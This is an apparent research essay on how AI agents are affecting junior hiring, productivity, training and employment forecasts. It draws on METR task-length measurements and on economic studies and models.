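METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best models at around 50 minutes in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, added that August. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the end of the year, at about five hours, according to a METR researcher's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In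 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Agents that can do a day's work on a software task therefore probably appeared in the first half of 2026.

| Study | Last month of data | Task length for the best models then |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Under an hour |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | March 2025 | 50 minutes |
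| Rice and Guerrini | December 2025 | 5 hours |
| Kharazian and colleagues | February 2026 | 5 hours or more |
| Azar and colleagues (starting pay) | June 2026 | Probably 16 hours or more |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Probably 16 hours or more |

The Danish results cover only chatbots, because the surveys didn't ask about other kinds of AI. The adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study were building AI into their work, but the models they used failed about half the time on hour-long tasks. The two studies that end in the winter of 2025–26 may cover some use of coding agents. Only the last few months of the payroll and starting-pay data could reflect agents that can do a day's work.

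Even data from those months would show little change, because workers aged 22 to 25 were mostly hired in the past four years. If employers cut hiring by 40 percent starting in January 2026, the group would be only about 5 percent smaller by the end of June (0.4 × 6/48).

The same arithmetic applies to the gap between young workers in exposed and unexposed occupations, which reached 15 percent after 32 months and 19 percent after 43. It grew by about 5.6 points a year at first and 4.4 points a year since. A single lasting cut in hiring in early 2023 would widen the gap at a similarly steady pace for about four years, after which it would stop growing. So the trend isn't evidence that employers keep making further cuts to hiring, or that agents have sped up the change. Starting pay should react sooner because it covers only new hires, but in Azar and colleagues' data the pay gap grew slightly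 less in the latest year than in the year before.

Software is also an easy case. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and agents do worse on messier work. Even among software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that can't tell these tasks apart in advance still has to check all of the agent's work.

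### Hiring can fall before the technology works

Junior employment at AI adopters began to fall in early 2023, when models were much weaker than any in the table. Hosseini and Lichtinger show how this could happen with a model of two periods. A new worker costs a wage and a hiring cost. If the firm expects AI to make some of its workers unnecessary in the next period, it also expects to pay for dismissals. It then hires only until the last worker's output is worth

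wage + hiring cost + β × dismissal cost,

where β, usually a little below 1, converts next period's cost into today's money. A firm that expects no dismissals leaves out the last term.

Suppose a worker's wage and hiring cost total $55,000, a dismissal costs $10,000 and β is 0.9. The expected dismissal then adds $9,000, or 16 percent, to the cost of each worker. If output grows with the square root of the number of workers, the firm employs 26 percent fewer people than it would if it expected no dismissals, even though AI can't yet do any of their work. If the firm sees only an even chance of having to dismiss them, it employs 15 percent fewer.

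This effect should be stronger where dismissals cost more. Humlum and Vestergaard describe hiring and firing costs as low in both Denmark and the United States. In France, the fall in hiring of young people on permanent contracts fits the model, since those contracts are hard to end, but it could have other explanations.

What happens after a firm stops hiring depends on whether it was right about AI. A firm might have 100 juniors, 20 of whom leave or are promoted each year. It normally replaces them all, but it now expects AI to do 40 percent of the juniors' work within two years, so it stops hiring and lets their number fall to 60. In the third year another 20 leave, and the firm finds out how much of the work AI can do.

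| Share of junior work AI can do | Juniors needed | What the firm does in year three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Hires 60 |
| 40 percent, as expected | 60 | Hires 20 |
| 80 percent | 20 | Dismisses 20 |

Payroll data would look the same in all three cases for two years. In the middle row, hiring returns to its old level even though AI did exactly what the firm expected, so a rebound in junior hiring would not prove that firms had overestimated AI.

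Hosseini and Lichtinger list some facts that suggest firms cut junior hiring in anticipation of what AI would do. Executives began to mention AI more often in calls with investors at the end of 2022, and IBM and other companies publicly linked hiring cuts to AI in 2023. Managers have also overestimated AI's effects before. In an April 2024 survey they cite, 78 percent of 804 US hiring managers anticipated layoffs of recent graduates because of AI, yet young workers' separation rates have fallen since 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that if firms overestimated what AI would soon do, the loss of junior jobs may be temporary.

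### Large effects can arrive late

Firms cut hiring early when they anticipate a technology's effects, but reorganizing can delay those effects even when the technology already works. In that case, measured productivity dips or stalls before it climbs, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year. AI makes them 11 percent faster, but ten of them spend the year redesigning workflows and training colleagues. The other 90 produce the $10 million that all 100 produced before, so a study of this firm would find no change in headcount or output per worker. Once the ten finish, the firm can dismiss them, or keep them and produce 11 percent more, even if AI makes no further progress.

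Official statistics mostly miss investment of this kind. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson for earlier computer technology. When they included the hidden investment that went with software and hardware, total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure.

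Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces were at the bottom of such a curve in 2024, since employers were already paying for training, integration and oversight. That may not be true of most American firms. Baslandze and colleagues found that most of the firms they surveyed had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions. A firm that has only bought subscriptions has made no hidden investment that could produce gains later, so small effects there mean that it has hardly started adopting AI.

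Small effects today are weak evidence that later effects will be small, and no evidence that they will be large, because a technology that never has large effects can look the same in its first few years as one that eventually does.

US productivity may have started to climb. Imas reports that the economist Jason Furman calculated growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent in the latest year of data, compared with an average of 2.2 percent over six years. Furman, once skeptical, now thinks AI may be contributing. But output per hour rises when firms produce more while hiring slowly, even if their caution about hiring has nothing to do with AI.

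Companies may also delay layoffs until a recession. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs finds that they have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last one more year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, headcounts in a growing economy understate how much work AI has already made unnecessary.

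### Who will train the experts?

Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that simple work gives beginners practice and also pays for their training. A firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the trainee to a rival, so it wants trainees to bring in revenue while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI reviews the contracts, that work no longer covers the cost of training the associate.

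In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Luis Rayo compare the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI (the floor) with that of a fully trained worker (the ceiling). AI can raise the floor by doing simple work by itself and raise the ceiling by making experts more productive. If the ceiling is more than e (about 2.72) times the floor, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

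A basic version of the model shows where e comes from. Trainees stay only if the pay they will earn once trained, discounted for the wait, beats what they could earn elsewhere with the skills they already have. An employer can get more years of cheap work by stretching out the training, but must then teach less at the start, so trainees produce less early on. The employer does best if trainees start at 1/e, or about 37 percent, of their final productivity. If AI can already do work above that level, trainees must start higher, and the employer has less left to teach in return for cheap work.

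Below the threshold, the employer's gain from training, as a share of its maximum, is

e × ln(R) / R,

where R is the ceiling divided by the floor. With the ceiling fixed, the gain is 94 percent of the maximum at R = 2, 73 percent at R = 1.5 and 41 percent at R = 1.2. So training doesn't collapse as soon as R drops below e. It is in trouble once AI alone comes close to matching a trained expert.

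Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) applies the argument to law firms. Associates who start with advanced work finish their training sooner, so partners get fewer years of cheap work from them and have less reason to hire them.

But faster learning also reduces the number of trainees a profession needs, as Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*. To keep the number of seniors steady, newly qualified juniors must replace the seniors who leave:

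juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave / (share of juniors who stay × share of juniors who qualify)

Suppose 10 percent of a profession's seniors and 20 percent of its juniors leave each year, and 10 percent of the remaining juniors qualify as seniors. Replacing the seniors who leave then takes 0.1/(0.8 × 0.1) = 1.25 juniors per senior. If AI doubles the rate at which juniors qualify, it takes only about 0.63, so junior posts could fall by half without causing a shortage of seniors.

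In the model, if AI raises productivity but not the speed of learning, the ratio of juniors to seniors stays the same in the long run. Firms first freeze junior hiring, then run short of seniors and rush to hire juniors. People who start their careers during the freeze become a "lost cohort", while the next cohort benefits from the shortage.

AI may not speed up learning. Imas describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software engineers learned to use a new programming library. Those with AI finished only about two minutes faster and scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it. Engineers who asked AI for explanations tended to score well, while those who had it do the whole task did badly. How much beginners learn may therefore depend on how employers let them use AI.

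If firms instead make entry-level jobs more demanding, a change that *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) calls seniorisation, they will favor beginners who already have the necessary skills. The evidence that firms are doing so is mixed.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) estimates how much lost training could slow economic growth. If AI automates 5 percent of entry-level tasks, long-run annual growth in US output per person falls by about 0.05 percentage points. At 30 percent, it falls by 0.35 points, enough to cancel a one-time productivity gain of 7 percent within 20 years. Ide presents these figures as illustrative. They leave out any new ideas that AI might produce and assume that human expertise will still be valuable decades from now.

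### What divides the forecasters?

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact on the US labor market. Both could be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the years up to 2030. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presents McCrory's statement as a refutation.

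Many economists expect slower change. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects the change to take "years and probably decades", with sudden shifts in particular roles but no lasting mass unemployment. Even Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study, thinks a "job apocalypse" is unlikely, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). By contrast, many employees of AI laboratories are convinced that AI will replace much work within several years, as Chandar (2025) reports in *AI and Labor Markets*.

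The two sides could disagree about what AI will be able to do, how fast firms will use it, or how much more customers will buy. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones, McCrory and colleagues calculate how much the first of these matters. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the economy grows 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median answers in their survey of US adults imply 8 percent higher GDP and 4 percent fewer cognitive jobs.

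The speed of adoption can matter just as much. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) simulate moderate AI progress and find that average wages rise by 28 percent if all workers adopt AI. When they add adoption costs, the gain shrinks to 0.3 percent, even though AI is equally capable in both versions.

Berger argues that forecasts combining very rapid growth with mass unemployment neglect demand, because they rarely explain what all the extra output is for. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario suggests that workers' spending need not collapse. In it, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but workers as a group would still earn more than before once GDP had grown by more than a third (0.60/0.45 ≈ 1.33). People who lost their jobs might not share in that income.

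Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will be able to do 60 percent of an industry's work by 2028. One expects firms to hand half of that work to AI by 2030, and the other expects them to hand over a tenth. The labor needed per unit of output falls by 30 percent under the first forecast and 6 percent under the second. If firms pass the whole saving on to customers and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the industry loses 16 percent of its jobs in the first case and 3 percent in the second. If the elasticity is 1, it loses none in either case.

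For the years to 2030, the most important disagreement is probably about how fast firms will adopt AI. AI has been improving at software tasks faster than even a METR researcher expected, and Berger's argument for slow change is mostly about how labor markets adjust. Over a longer period, AI's capability matters more. New demand creates jobs only if people do some of the new work better or more cheaply than AI, and Chandar considers it unknown whether they will.

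### Signs to watch through 2028

By 2028, firms will have had agents long enough for payroll records to show some of the effects. The three readings predict different combinations of changes.

| | Substitution | Augmentation | Concentration of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separations of senior staff in exposed jobs | Rise | Stay low | Rise, except among people who approve work |
| Output per worker at heavy AI users | Rises as headcount falls | Rises along with pay | Rises, with fewer people approving the output |
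| Junior hiring at heavy AI users | Stays low even when sales grow | Recovers | Recovers less than senior hiring |

A rise in separations among senior workers would be the most informative change, because firms' anticipation of AI can't easily explain it. A firm that limits hiring now to avoid dismissals later has no reason to dismiss experienced staff before AI can do their work. In a recession, senior workers will lose jobs whether or not their work is exposed to AI, so researchers will need to compare the two groups.

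If employers made one lasting cut in hiring in 2023, the employment gap between young workers in exposed and unexposed occupations should stop widening around early 2027. If the gap kept growing into 2028, that would mean employers had cut hiring again. The dashboard described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks employment by age and exposure every month, so any change should be visible quickly.

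Output per worker is harder to interpret because it rises under all three readings and may stall while firms reorganize. It is most useful when compared with pay and headcount at firms that reorganized early. Researchers could use software companies' code review logs to check whether fewer people approve the work.

Chandar proposes an experiment that would address the biggest weakness in the existing comparisons. An AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms, and researchers could compare their hiring with that of firms that got no offer. Random selection would make growing firms equally common in both groups. The experiment still couldn't detect a hiring freeze that affected both groups equally.
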